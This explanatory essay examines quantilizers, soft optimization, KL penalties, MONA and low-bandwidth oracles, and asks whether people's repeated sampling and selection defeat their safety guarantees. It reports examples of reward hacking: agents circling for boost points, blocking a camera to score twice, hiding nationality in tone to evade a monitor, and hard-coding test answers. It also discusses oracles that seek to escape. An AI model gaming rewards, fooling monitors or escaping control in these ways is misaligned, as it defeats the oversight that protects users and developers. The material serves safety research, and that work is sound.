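# Do human outer loops defeat the purpose of quantilization and soft optimization?

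## Quantilizers, soft optimization and the people who rerun them

Soft optimization, also called mild optimization, is any method that limits how hard an AI system pushes towards its stated goal. The argument for such a limit is that the stated goal is usually a proxy, a measurable score that stands in for what people want. A system that drives a proxy to its extreme can reach outcomes that score very well but that nobody wanted. The best-known soft design is the quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2015 while she was a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). A quantilizer picks at random among the better-scoring actions that a person might ordinarily take, instead of searching for the action with the highest score.

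People can rerun these systems, though. A user who dislikes one answer asks for another, or asks for twenty and keeps one. A company trains its next model on the answers that customers kept. Any such process outside the system is an outer loop. It selects outputs, as the system does, so it may supply the optimization that the designers deliberately left out.

### Why pressing hard on a proxy goes wrong

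*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) cites a learning system that trained on the racing game CoastRunners, with the game's score as its reward. It ended up travelling in a small circle, hitting the same boost repeatedly, and never finished the race. For ordinary players, the score is presumably a good enough measure of racing, but it stops being one under a search thorough enough to find the circling trick.

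*Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems in the theory of rational agents, sorts failures of this kind by the strength of optimization at which they tend to appear. Even weak selection suffers from noise, because a top scorer is partly lucky. Somewhat stronger optimization relies on correlations that aren't causal, so raising the proxy doesn't advance the goal. Still stronger optimization reaches extreme cases, far from any in which people had checked the proxy. At the strongest levels, adversaries manipulate the proxy on purpose. A trial with weak optimization is a poor test for adversaries, because they have little reason to reveal themselves until the optimization is strong.

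*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical account of how small an error in an agent's values is enough to cause a bad outcome. In one example, a railway junction has two trains and two switches, giving four possible settings. People value the settings at 0.9 if both trains go straight, 0.7 or 0.4 if one train turns and loses time (depending on which one), and 0 if both turn and collide. The agent agrees with people about the first three settings but values the collision at 1.0. It passes any test that tolerates disagreement on a quarter of the settings, but at full optimization it crashes the trains.

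The result is harsher in a continuous world because, for any test, however strict, some proxy passes it and still leads to the worst possible state. Roughly, this proxy copies the true values but adds a spike at the worst state, so thin that the test almost never samples it. Giving the agent a complete list of human concerns does not help either. A restaurant agent that cares about both meals served and customer satisfaction, but trades them off differently from its owners, can sacrifice satisfaction entirely.

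These are proofs that bad proxies exist. Cross and colleagues concede that their spiked proxy is not natural, and they do not estimate how likely training is to produce it. But the catastrophe in their theorems occurs in the limit of optimizing power, so a designer who cannot rule out a bad proxy still has a reason to cap that power. They draw this conclusion too, and suggest quantilizers as one possible approach.

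### What a soft optimizer should refrain from

In *Mild optimization*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, Eliezer Yudkowsky starts with an AI whose task is to paint one car pink. A mild optimizer paints the car and stops, rather than using up the planet to raise the probability of a pink car from 0.999 to 0.9999.

The obvious way to get this behaviour is to build what economists call a satisficer, which here would accept any plan with at least a 95% chance of success. But a monstrous plan with a 99.999999% chance of success also meets that cut-off, and so does building a second AI that maximizes without restraint and having it do the painting. A satisficer has no reason to prefer the modest plan to either. Yudkowsky considers this the central difficulty, because softness does little good if an AI can shed it by delegating its work.

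Quantilizers partly address this problem. A quantilizer chooses among the plans that score well enough, picking each roughly in proportion to how often ordinary behaviour would produce it. If ordinary people hardly ever respond to a painting job by building an unrestrained AI, the quantilizer will hardly ever do so either.

### The quantilizer and its guarantee

A quantilizer is defined by a base distribution D, a proxy score U and a fraction q between 0 and 1. D could give each action the probability that a competent person would take it, and people should regard D as ordinary and reasonably safe. The quantilizer ranks all actions by expected score and goes down the list from the top until their base probabilities add up to q. (If the last action would push the total past q, only the part of its probability needed to reach q counts.) It then draws one action at random from this slice, in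 proportion to the probabilities counted. When q = 1, it imitates D. As q shrinks towards 0, it becomes a maximizer over the actions that D gives a nonzero probability.

The safety guarantee takes two lines. An action in the slice had probability D(a) to begin with, and restricting the draw to the slice divides that by the slice's total, q. An action outside the slice gets probability zero. So for every action the quantilizer's probability Q(a) satisfies

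Q(a) ≤ D(a) / q.

The density ratio Q(a)/D(a) is how many times more likely selection has made the action. Each doubling of the ratio is one bit of selection, so keeping the top eighth is three bits and keeping the top tenth is about 3.3.

Now let c(a) be the hidden cost of an action, meaning the harm that the score leaves out. Multiply both sides by c(a) and add up over all actions:

Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a) c(a).

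A quantilizer's expected hidden cost is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. This bound holds even if nobody knows what the hidden costs are or which actions carry them. MIRI's *New paper*, which announces Taylor's work, puts the bound at 10 times the base cost for q = 0.1 and 100 times for q = 0.01.

The railway junction gives a worked example for q = 0.1. Suppose (these frequencies are invented) that a human signaller sends both trains straight 90% of the time, turns only the second train 7% of the time, turns only the first 2.9% of the time, and causes a collision 0.1% of the time. The quantilizer uses the faulty values from before, which rank the collision highest at 1.0 and "both straight" next at 0.9. The top tenth of the base probability is then made up of the collision's 0.1% and 9.9% from "both straight". Dividing by 0.1 gives a 1% chance of a collision and a 99% chance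 of "both straight", the best setting. The risk of a crash is ten times the signaller's, which is the most the bound allows. A maximizer with the same faulty values crashes the trains every time. By human values, the average outcome is 0.891 for the quantilizer and about 0.871 for the signaller, so some of the benefit of optimizing survives even with a proxy this bad, though this doesn't settle whether a 1% chance of a crash is acceptable.

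Taylor also proved that the quantilizer gets the highest expected score of any method that keeps expected cost within 1/q times the base cost, whatever the hidden costs are. A method that makes some action more than 1/q times as likely as the base distribution does would break this limit if the hidden costs fell entirely on that action. Every method that meets the limit must therefore keep each action's probability within 1/q times its base probability. Under that cap, the way to maximize expected score is to give the highest-scoring actions as much probability as allowed, starting from the top, which is what a quantilizer does.

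### When the guarantee holds

The word "cost" hides some assumptions, and Carey brings them into the open. In his version, true performance is the sum of an explicit reward U, which the designer wrote down, and an implicit reward I, which the designer did not. A base distribution made of human demonstrations is "k-adequate" if the implicit reward averages no worse than −k across it. The thought is that a teacher may forget to mention some requirement, but should at least respect it when demonstrating the task. If I is never positive, a quantilizer's true performance averages at least

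E[U under Q] − k/q.

So the hidden part must only subtract, which means the score may overstate an action's value but not understate it. Carey extends the theorem to hidden rewards with a known ceiling, though the guarantee is weaker. If hidden benefits have no ceiling, the guarantee disappears, because enormous harms and enormous benefits could cancel out, leaving a low average net harm in the base distribution. A quantilizer might keep the harms, multiply them by 1/q and drop the benefits. This is a real worry for actions with large and unpredictable consequences, and MIRI lists it among the design's known weaknesses.

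The base distribution must also have a low expected cost, since the theorem only limits the quantilizer's expected cost to a multiple of it. A tenfold increase may be fine when the original risk is negligible, but perhaps not when it is the rate at which people commit fraud.

Plain imitation guarantees the base distribution's average score minus k. Quantilizing improves on this guarantee only if it raises the average score by more than k(1/q − 1), which is 9k at q = 0.1. If the top tenth of ordinary actions scores only a little above the average, imitation is the safer choice.

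Carey tested quantilization on three simulated tasks with deliberately flawed rewards. In one, a hopping robot earned reward for leaning forward, although the aim was for it to stay up and travel. Agents trained directly on the flawed rewards by reinforcement learning exploited the flaws in all three tasks, and the quantilizers did better each time. Compared with plain imitation, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 did much better on the hopping task, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse on the other two, a car on a hill and a pinball game. Yet pinball was the only task for which the theorem gave a guarantee. Part of the explanation may be that a real quantilizer learns from a limited sample of demonstrations and only approximates the distribution in the theorem.

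### The KL penalty, a practical relative

Developers of language models seldom use quantilizers by name. What they commonly use is a penalty on change. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a reward model to predict human ratings, and then train the language model to earn a high reward from it. To keep the language model from drifting into outputs that the reward model misjudges, they subtract a penalty:

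expected reward − β × KL(P‖D).

Here P is the model in training, D is the reference model it started from, and β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from D. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the method, describes as a measure of how much one distribution differs from another. It equals the sum of P(x) log(P(x)/D(x)) over all outputs x. Benjamin Kolb's project proposal *Scalable Soft Optimization* counts this kind of training as soft optimization, though mainly as a baseline to improve on.

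The density ratio from the quantilizer's guarantee appears in this formula too, but inside an average. KL divergence is the mean logarithm of the density ratio over the outputs that the new model produces, and this mean can be low even when the ratio for one output is very large. For example, a model might behave like its reference 99% of the time and otherwise produce one particular output, to which the reference gives a one-in-a-billion chance. The KL divergence is only about 0.15 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), but that output has become ten million times likelier. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 can have a KL divergence of 2.3 nats, about fifteen times as much, while no output becomes more than ten times likelier.

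Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that enormous errors are rare but not extremely rare, some policies earn an arbitrarily high reward at an arbitrarily small KL divergence while being no more useful than the reference model. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, the KL penalty works, and relaxing it improves true quality. The two open reward models they examined looked light-tailed on the whole, though they doubt that real errors are independent of quality. Heavy tails are also a problem for a quantilizer with a very small q. When Kwa and colleagues model optimization as keeping only outputs above a rising reward threshold, the average true value of those outputs falls back to the base average. The quantilizer's cap on harm still holds, but the user gains nothing from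 the extra selection.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), which deals with training against automatic answer-checkers, makes the related point that the KL penalty limits how much a model changes but not in which direction. The chance that the model cheats the checker is guaranteed to stay small if the reference model rarely cheats and the KL bound is tight, so here too much depends on the quality of the reference model.

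### Four outer loops

Suppose a user asks a quantilizer for a business plan. The base distribution consists of plans that competent consultants might write, the score is predicted profit, and q is 0.1. A few of these plans have high predicted profits only because they rely on deceiving customers, which the score does not account for. A single draw from the quantilizer is at most ten times as likely to produce such a plan as a consultant is.

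If the first plan seems dull, the user can keep drawing new plans until one satisfies her. The number of draws isn't fixed in advance and depends on how demanding she is.

She could also ask for twenty plans at the outset and keep the one she likes most, which researchers call best-of-n selection (here n = 20). This is much like what a quantilizer does internally. A natural way to build one, described in the forum post *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, is to train a model to imitate what people do, sample from it several times and return the top-ranked output. More samples make the result more powerful and, according to the post, potentially more dangerous, as it moves away from what people ordinarily do. By choosing among twenty plans, she adds a second round of selection, with her own taste as the score. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) also studies selection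 among finished outputs, alongside training and prompting, as a way of optimizing a proxy.

After choosing a business plan, the user can also ask for a pricing scheme that fits it, then a marketing campaign for the pricing scheme, then letters to suppliers, and so on through a hundred requests, each building on the previous result. Even if a consultant could have written each response, the hundred steps together may produce a business that no consultant would have set up. Taylor found that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, which have this structure, and the effect of repetition needs to be calculated separately.

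In the slowest loop, the developer collects the plans that users kept and trains the next model on them. If that model then supplies the base distribution, a plan that used to be in the top tenth may now be average, and the new quantilizer selects from the top tenth of the shifted distribution. One commenter on *Quantilizers and Generative Models* proposed doing something similar deliberately, by feeding a model's outputs back into its training so that its standard for pretty good work rises over time. The commenter did not know whether this would be safer than asking for exceptional work directly. In this loop, q never changes and the guarantee still holds for each model relative to its own base distribution, but it no longer limits how far the system can move from the consultants' plans it started with.

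The quantilizer does not malfunction in any of these loops. Yudkowsky worried that a soft system might build a hard optimizer, and a quantilizer guards against that to some extent, because building one is rare under the base distribution. But the outer loop consists of customers, managers and training teams who are already there, and no setting of q governs their choices. They may choose by the same flawed score as the system, or by something closer to what people want. The dispute is about whether a limit on one run also limits what reaches the world.

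## The objection: a limit on the machine leaves the optimizing to its users

When MIRI announced the quantilizer, it gave the example of an AI that tries to win as much money as possible on the stock market, with no regard for whether it causes a crash. Suppose a trading firm uses a quantilizer to avoid this risk. The base distribution consists of strategies that human traders might use, the score is predicted profit, and q is 0.1. Suppose also (the figures are invented) that one in 10,000 of the traders' strategies would set off a crash, and that these strategies have the highest predicted profits. One draw then has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being a crash strategy. But if the firm's analysts draw a hundred strategies and trade on the one with the highest predicted profit, the chance of a crash rises to about 9.5%.

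The quantilizer has kept its guarantee on every one of those draws. The objection to soft optimization is that this doesn't help the market much:

1. The guarantee covers a single draw.
2. Harm depends on the output that people finally act on.
3. Users and institutions often want better results than a single draw gives, and they can get them by drawing again, choosing or retraining.
4. They choose by proxies of their own, such as profit, sales or a good first impression.
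5. So the people and the machine together optimize a proxy harder than the machine's limit allows.

The first premise is simply the theorem, since the cost bound applies to the distribution of one output and has no term for what people do with it. The second is true of systems that supply drafts or advice, because ninety-nine unused strategies in a folder harm nobody. (If the system places trades itself, every run carries a risk, and repetition is a problem even without any choosing.)

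On the third premise, Arbital notes that if good long-run outcomes are very improbable given the status quo, a quantilizer would tend to fall short of them. People who want such outcomes therefore have a reason to keep optimizing. Gwern's essay *Adding Bits Beats AI Slop* (2025) describes the same pressure on a small scale, in making illustrations with image generators. The first picture from a three-word prompt is dull because a viewer who guesses the prompt has nothing more to learn from it. To illustrate a theory that a short story is secretly about vampires, Gwern wanted children skating near a New England church at sunset, in the style of a German Expressionist print. Almost all the samples were unsuitable, and getting one worth keeping took many rounds of variations and repairs. Better image models would shorten this work, but Gwern expects some of it to remain as long as the model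 lacks information about the context or what the author means to convey.

The objection depends most on the fourth premise. If the analysts could recognise a crash strategy and throw it out, the extra draws would make the firm safer. The objection only works if people share some of the machine's blind spots, though they don't have to use the same score. For example, a manager may pick the business plan that sounds most convincing, rather than the one with the highest predicted profit, and still end up with a plan that deceives customers.

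There is a precedent for counting the users' choices, though someone might object that they are no concern of the machine's designer. Arbital proposes that if a soft optimizer deliberately creates another optimizer, or lets one arise because that is the easy way to do the job, the new optimizer's power should count against the limit. The rule doesn't extend to users, but a trading strategy produced by a thousandfold selection is equally extreme whether a subroutine or an analyst did the selecting.

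### The harmless text predictor

The forum writer Veedrac took this thought much further in *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* (2022). Veedrac argues that the danger comes from strongly optimized results, whichever part of a system does the searching, and that agents (systems that act to achieve goals) are just the usual way such results do damage.

In the post's story, a developer has built a text predictor and believes it is safe. The model has no goals, keeps no memory between runs, and can think ahead only about as far as a person could in ten seconds. The developer asks for the best way to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model's answer is to buy them online. When the developer asks for a better way, the model outputs a short script that would prompt it for a list of ideas, prompt it again for code to carry out each idea, and run whatever code came back.

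The developer reads the script and does not run it. Veedrac imagines what might happen if the developer did. The script might crash, or place a pile of unwanted orders. But one call to the model might produce a suggestion to keep track of the remaining time, another a rewrite of the parent program to make this possible, and another a database of earlier attempts. The best-coordinated branch then shuts down the others. Soon there is a large and ruthless search for paperclips, although the model is no smarter than before, because the search is, in Veedrac's words, "evolving around the model" rather than inside it.

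Prohibitions achieve little in the story. If the model may not call itself, it proposes calling another model. If it may only advise the human owners of a paperclip factory, it helps them invent self-replicating nanotechnology, and they then have a machine that could kill everyone if given the wrong instructions.

The model's first answer was fine. The runaway script appeared only because the developer rejected that answer and asked for a better one, which is already a short outer loop.

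Still, the text predictor is not a quantilizer. Its developer relied on what it lacked, such as goals and memory, and set no limit on how good an answer could be. A quantilizer has that limit, so a single draw would seldom produce a self-calling script unless people who need paperclips often write such scripts. The later part of the story does threaten quantilizers, because something outside the model keeps calling it and building on the results.

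### Objections to the story

One reader of *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* summarized its message as the claim that agency is "orthogonal" to optimization power, meaning roughly that the two can vary independently, and Veedrac called this a reasonable takeaway. A critic in the comments thought the claim clearly false on any reasonable definition of the terms. The critic argued that agents have to think while they carry out a plan, so it is misleading to imagine all the optimizing done beforehand and the agency added at the end. Veedrac answered that the post's story contains no such finished plan, because the model produces each step on demand. In Veedrac's account, producing good next steps is optimization power, and carrying them out is agency. The critic then admitted to not having read the post very carefully, but stood by the concern.

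The critic is right that the post is loose, since it never gives a measure of optimization. But if thinking during execution matters as much as the critic believes, outer loops become more worrying, because a user who sees each result before making the next request supplies the feedback that a plan made in advance would lack.

Another commenter denied that optimized outputs are usually dangerous, arguing that measuring a piece of wood to the nearest atom might take dangerous capabilities but would produce only a number on paper. Veedrac replied that the number is safe because such a narrow task leaves little room for optimization, whereas a baseball sufficiently optimized for speed would end the world. The two then largely agreed that human life depends on many conditions, such as the oxygen content of the air, staying within narrow ranges, and that pushing one quantity to an extreme tends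 to push others out of range. If so, the danger of an outer loop depends on what people use it to select. Choosing a product name from a hundred draws is probably harmless, but choosing a trading strategy that way may be riskier because the strategy acts on a market that other people depend on.

### Quantilizers and narrow channels

The missing measure of optimization can be a count of bits. A perfect optimizer, which always finds the best option open to it, performs as well with only n bits of output as a quantilizer with q = 2⁻ⁿ (equivalently, n = log₂(1/q)), up to a constant number of extra bits. The proof sketch has to show that each can match the other.

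Suppose the best strategy that the optimizer can specify in n bits has a base probability of at least 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁺ᶜ⁾, where c is a constant. A quantilizer with q = 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁺ᶜ⁾ fills its slice from the top of the ranking, and the optimizer's strategy has enough probability to fill the whole slice by itself. The slice therefore contains no worse strategy, so every draw does at least as well as the optimizer.

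In the other direction, the optimizer needs a short description of a good strategy. A pseudorandom generator, which is a short program whose output looks random, can produce a numbered list of strategies sampled from the base distribution. About one in 2ⁿ of these belongs to the quantilizer's top slice, so the first 10 × 2ⁿ entries should include about ten such strategies. The chance that they include none is around 1 in 22,000. The optimizer takes the best of these entries, which on average is at least as good as a random draw from the slice. Sending the entry's number takes about n + 3.3 bits, plus a fixed number of bits for the generator and the instruction to carry out that entry.

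Both halves depend on how bits encode strategies. The first half assumes that strategies with short descriptions are fairly common in the base distribution. This is true if random bits specify the strategy in a prefix-free code (one where no complete description is the beginning of a longer one), because an n-bit description then has probability 2⁻ⁿ. It may also be true of a robot that moves at random in a rich environment, since it could happen to walk to a computer and type in a short program. The second half assumes that the optimizer's message can include a program and that something in the world will run it.

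The constants matter too, because a quantilizer with q = 0.1 corresponds to 3.3 bits, far less than the generator program alone would need. The general equivalence therefore reveals little about quantilizers this mild, and much more about those with a very small q.

The equivalence is about performance, while the safety of a quantilizer depends on its base distribution, so objections to the older proposal of limiting a powerful AI's output don't automatically apply to quantilizers. Suppose a humanoid robot is supposed to make coffee. If the base distribution consists of random motor commands, nearly all of them make the robot twitch on the floor, and only an extremely small q gives anything useful. Now suppose people steer the robot with a joystick and succeed half the time. A quantilizer that has learned from their attempts, with q = 0.25, will succeed every time, provided its score ranks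 successes above failures. The matching optimizer can use the same imitation of humans as its generator, so it needs only two bits, enough to pick the best of four random human attempts, and it succeeds 15 times out of 16. With either the quantilizer or the optimizer, the robot does only what a person with a joystick might have done.

However, the two designs could differ internally. A superintelligence limited to a two-bit channel might get around it, for instance by tampering with the computer's memory. That worry is less obvious with a system that only imitates people and ranks the results.

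### The bits that people add

In these terms, users add their own bits of selection to the machine's. The trading firm's quantilizer has 3.3 bits, and choosing one strategy out of a hundred adds up to 6.6 more. The total is about ten bits, the same as for a quantilizer with q = 0.001, even though the machine's setting hasn't changed. All ten bits select for predicted profit only because the analysts rank strategies by the machine's own score. If they chose by the elegance of the write-up, some of their bits would select for elegance instead.

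Prompts also supply bits. Carey (2021), in *RyanCarey's Shortform*, observed that a language model trained on human text can be seen as a quantilizer whose q is the probability that a human would write the user's prompt. The prompt confines the model to texts that begin with it, which divides their base probability by the probability of the prompt. A one-in-a-million prompt therefore supplies about 20 bits. Carey concluded that any quantilizer guarantee for such a model is very weak.

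A prompt can also select for power directly. According to *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, asking for the plans of a "good and extremely capable person" raises the odds of a bad outcome even when the user takes only one sample. The model might write as a biologist whose very beneficial invention also makes engineered pandemics more likely.

Gwern tried to count the bits that a person's choices contribute to a finished illustration. For one picture of an eye in a jar, the total was at most 65. The text prompt contributed up to 20 bits, and five to ten rounds of picking the best of four samples contributed up to another 20. The rest came from Gwern's stored taste ratings, a style reference and some editing. A careless blogger's picture has fewer than ten bits. All these figures are upper bounds, because many of a person's choices are predictable.

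Gwern's sixty-five bits far exceed the quantilizer's three, but most of them specify what the picture shows and how it looks. Selecting for such details can make an output extremely rare without making it harmful. A letter that mentions a particular street address is rare in the same way. The bit count limits how much likelier a bad output could have become, but the actual increase may be far smaller. A defender of quantilizers could also treat the prompt as part of the task and define the base distribution as whatever people do when given that task. The prompt's bits would then no longer count, but the base distribution would have to be safe for every task that anyone might set.

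### A weaker guarantee or a worthless one

Outer loops clearly weaken the guarantee, but that doesn't necessarily make it worthless. In the trading example, the guaranteed upper limit on the chosen strategy's risk rises from ten times the traders' risk to a thousand times. It rises even if the analysts choose wisely, because the guarantee has to cover the case where they choose badly.

The second claim depends on how rare the harmful strategy is and how many bits of selection the loop adds. The limit on the probability of a crash is useless once the multiplier raises it to 100%. For a strategy that one trader in 10,000 would use, this takes about 13 bits. For a strategy that one trader in a billion would use, it takes about 30, and the firm's ten bits would still leave the risk at most about one in a million. Some loops have no fixed number of bits, such as when a user redraws until satisfied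 or a developer keeps retraining. The original guarantee lapses in those cases, but a disaster may still be unlikely.

The value of a quantilizer also depends on what the firm would otherwise use. A commenter on *Quantilizers and Generative Models* argued that quantilizers should be safer than other kinds of AI, though not safer than the generative models they are built on, when the base distribution is safe and the task doesn't require very hard filtering. A firm that draws a hundred strategies is filtering fairly hard, but it still benefits from using a quantilizer. It picks a crash strategy about one time in ten, whereas with a maximizer it would have picked one on the first run. At three thousand draws the figure rises to 95%, so the firm gains little by using the quantilizer instead of the maximizer.

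## The defence: human choice is accountable, slower and safe enough

When the trading firm keeps one strategy out of a hundred, it adds 6.6 bits of selection whether an analyst or a script chooses. Defenders of human choice think it still matters who chooses. An analyst can explain her pick, and colleagues can argue with the explanation. She needs an afternoon to read the strategies, which leaves time to notice that something is wrong. She may also want only a strategy somewhat better than one she could have found herself.

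Each of these points supports a separate reply to the objection, and each reply has its own assumptions. The writers who developed them were mostly defending human direction of AI systems in general, and none addressed the objection by name. How their arguments apply to people who rerun a quantilizer is therefore partly inference.

### Choosing for reasons

In *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, Ought, a research organisation that builds the AI research assistant Elicit, distinguishes two ways to supervise a machine-learning system. People can adjust the whole system until its final results improve, or they can divide the task into steps they understand and supervise the reasoning in each step. Ought argues for supervising the steps.

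Archaeologists dating the oldest stone tools can't check their estimates against the true dates, but they can reason about the age of the sediment around the tools. Ought sketches a similar procedure for deciding whether to take iron supplements: make the question precise, search for studies, discard those that cover the wrong population or aren't randomised trials, and draw an answer from the rest. Anyone who doubts the answer can review the steps.

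The safety argument starts from the problem that proxies can be gamed. Ought expects that if the easiest way to raise an outcome measure is to compromise a sensor or corrupt an institution, this will eventually happen. People may be able to prevent it if they understand what each part of a system does and why it should work.

One argument for a human outer loop is that someone who chooses a plan for reasons has to answer for them. If the plan goes wrong, her colleagues can find the step that failed, ask why she approved it, and judge similar steps more strictly from then on. If a script picked the plan because it had the highest predicted profit, they can only dispute the prediction.

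Much human selection doesn't meet this standard, though. Ought describes three versions of an AI adviser for business decisions. One learns from business returns. Another imitates decisions that look good to a human supervisor beforehand, after the supervisor has examined them thoroughly with AI tools. In a mixed version, an opaque predictor of long-term results chooses among several decisions that all look good to people. The trading firm's analysts, who rank strategies by predicted profit, are partway towards the version that learns from returns. The reply covers a manager who reads twenty business plans and keeps the one whose reasoning she can defend, but not one who sorts them by projected revenue.

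### MONA: training on approval

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) turned this preference into a training method called MONA, short for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. They wanted to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which a system takes an early step, such as disabling a sensor, that increases its reward only later.

Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages such plans. At each step t it favours the action with the highest expected total of present and future rewards:

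r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T).

An early step therefore gets credit for everything that follows from it, whether or not anyone understands why it helped. MONA favours the action a, in situation s, with the highest value of

immediate reward(s, a) + approval(s, a).

The approval is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task. Training never passes credit back from later steps to earlier ones. The system can still learn to carry out long plans, but the foresight in them has to come from the overseer.

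The system can still do things the overseer couldn't do unaided. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval correctly reflects how well an expert would do from the resulting position, a perfectly trained MONA agent earns at least as much reward as the expert. David Lindner, who co-developed MONA, gave an everyday example on the AI safety podcast AXRP. Lindner often recognises that a student's research proposal is excellent but couldn't have thought of it. Human selection in general relies on the same hope, that people can choose better plans than they could devise and still understand what they choose.

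In one experiment, an agent on a small grid has to push a single box into a hole. It earns 1 point for each box that goes in and loses 0.01 for each step. A camera monitors the hole and ends the game when it detects a box falling in. An agent that first blocks the camera's view with a box can push in two boxes and score twice. The researchers replaced the human overseer's approval with a formula that calculated how much reward a well-behaved expert would go on to earn from the new position. Blocking the camera doesn't help an expert who intends to push in only one box, so it earns no extra approval.

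*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives the final figures for neural-network agents from the original team's released data. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent cheated 91.5% of the time, by blocking the camera and scoring twice, and did the task as intended 7.7% of the time. With MONA, it never cheated and did the task as intended 99.9% of the time. Farquhar and colleagues also varied how many steps ahead the training looked, and found that the cheating came back at long horizons. When they added random errors to the approval, the agent had to look several steps ahead to do the task well, but it still succeeded without cheating over a range of horizons.

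That formula came from an expert policy that already behaved as intended. Heath replaced it with classifiers trained on examples to tell intended behaviour from cheating, which are closer to a fallible overseer. In the best run, the agent never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath's training runs lasted at most 3,072 steps, against about a million in the original. An agent that fails at almost everything has little opportunity to cheat, so the result is weak evidence that fallible approval is safe.

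### Approving before the result is known

In their blog post *MONA*, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah insist that approval must depend on how good an action seems to the evaluator, not on what actually happens afterwards. The evaluator may listen to the agent's explanation or spend thousands of hours researching the likely consequences.

Another of the team's experiments shows why. A language model had to summarize a loan application without revealing the applicant's nationality, and then decide on the loan from the summary alone. In the invented data, nationality predicted the right decision every time and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to convey nationality through tone, describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. Under MONA, it reached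 about 70% accuracy, the best possible without nationality.

The researchers then changed only the source of the approval. A separate, frozen model made the loan decision from each summary, and they used the outcome as the approval. The tone of the summaries began to reveal nationality again, even though training still optimized only one step ahead.

Farquhar and colleagues rank ways of giving approval by how much they depend on outcomes. At the safest end, an overseer approves an action only if it would help the overseer finish the task personally. At the other end, the overseer lets the whole plan run in the real world, then calculates the approval from the final reward. They call this "recreating RL" and think it has no safety benefit.

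Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who had analysed the idea in 2023 under the name process-based supervision, makes the same distinction. In his account, an auditor judges a proposed step without carrying it out, and the system is never trained on the real consequences of its actions. Training on those consequences would reward whatever produced them, which may include gaining money or influence that nobody wanted the system to have. When Byrnes asked in a comment on the MONA post whether this was the same idea, one of the MONA researchers said it was.

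By this standard, a manager who keeps the business plans that made money last year and asks for more like them is doing slow reinforcement learning and no longer approving plans for reasons. A developer is also doing slow reinforcement learning if she retrains a model on plans that customers kept because they had worked.

A manager whose judgement improves with experience is a harder case. One commenter on the MONA post suggested an approver that learns over time which ideas work. A reply warned that an approver trained to succeed at the task would learn to accept whatever a stronger model advised, and would then constrain nothing. But an approver who never looks at results can't find out that she is wrong. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers show overseers simulated outcomes to help them see through flattery. Rohin Shah, a co-author, would also relax the rule slightly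 for an agent that operates a computer, letting the overseer see the immediate effect of each action because this seems safe and avoids silly mistakes.

### What approval can't catch

Accountability protects people only if the approver can recognise a bad plan, and whether they can is partly an empirical question. Filan described the approver most likely to fail as one who foresees that a step will pay off but doesn't see that it will do so by foul means. An approver who can't foresee the payoff has no reason to reward the step, and one who also sees the foul means will reject it. Filan's example was a new corporate structure that promises large profits, which turn out to depend on something shady. Lindner expected such cases to be uncommon for a person thinking a plan through, but agreed that a prediction market could fail this way. Traders who realised that a plan would score well might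 bid up its price, and the overseer would approve it without knowing why. The trading firm's analysts are in a similar position if they can see a strategy's predicted profit but not the crash it would cause.

MONA also doesn't prevent cheating within a single step. The agent still has an incentive to make its current proposal look as good as possible. In a coding experiment, it sometimes passed its tests by listing the expected answer to each one instead of solving the problem. Best-of-n selection is a single step in this sense, because the user picks the most appealing of twenty finished plans. By MONA's reasoning, each choice would therefore need to be small enough that a mistake does little damage. Lindner's rule of thumb is to use the longest step in which the system couldn't cause a catastrophe or set up a plan that people couldn't recover from. Choosing a paragraph for a report easily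 passes this test, but choosing a trading strategy may not.

Byrnes accepts that the method stops training from rewarding real-world power-seeking, but expects the system's explanations to become more elaborate over time and gradually turn into manipulation or disinformation where the auditor can't check them. Byrnes considers this much less bad than a system that manipulates people into helping it escape, and worries more about lost performance. For example, an AI designing an aeroplane might propose asking a bolt supplier what temperature its factory tempers steel at. The question might be excellent, but an auditor couldn't tell whether it was better than a thousand similar ones without redoing much of the design work. If Byrnes is right, people who approve only what they understand will get much less out of their systems, and they'll be tempted to judge by results instead.

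### A short list of answers

The second reply to the objection is that people add selection slowly and in small amounts, with pauses in which they can notice trouble and stop. Someone who picks one draft out of four passes at most two bits of information back to the system, and has to read the drafts first. An automated training run can score millions of outputs that nobody reads.

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) studies oracles, which are AIs that can only answer questions. It makes the worst-case assumption that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, wants to escape, and knows of a message that would get people to release it. The paper's low-bandwidth oracle has to choose its answer from a short list that people have good reason to think safe. In the extreme case, the list contains only "yes" and "no". A longer list might name the companies on a stock exchange,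 and the question might be which share will do best over the next week. At the end of the week, the oracle gets a reward that depends on how its choice performed, and the episode ends.

In this design, people don't need to understand the oracle's reasons, and the oracle learns from outcomes, which MONA rules out. The design's safety comes from the short list and from the oracle optimising only the reward for its next answer. An oracle that also optimised later rewards might give a series of answers that were individually harmless but dangerous in combination.

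Using several oracles can lead to the same problem. Suppose people are confident that any message of up to 5 bits is safe, but they have a question with 1,024 possible answers, which takes 10 bits. They could ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the rest. Each half would come from a safe list of 32, but nobody has checked the 1,024 combinations, and each oracle might contribute half of a dangerous message. Armstrong and O'Rourke propose checking each oracle's answer, rewarding the oracle and shutting it down before starting the next. This is impossible if people can't tell whether the first half is right until they have seen the other half.

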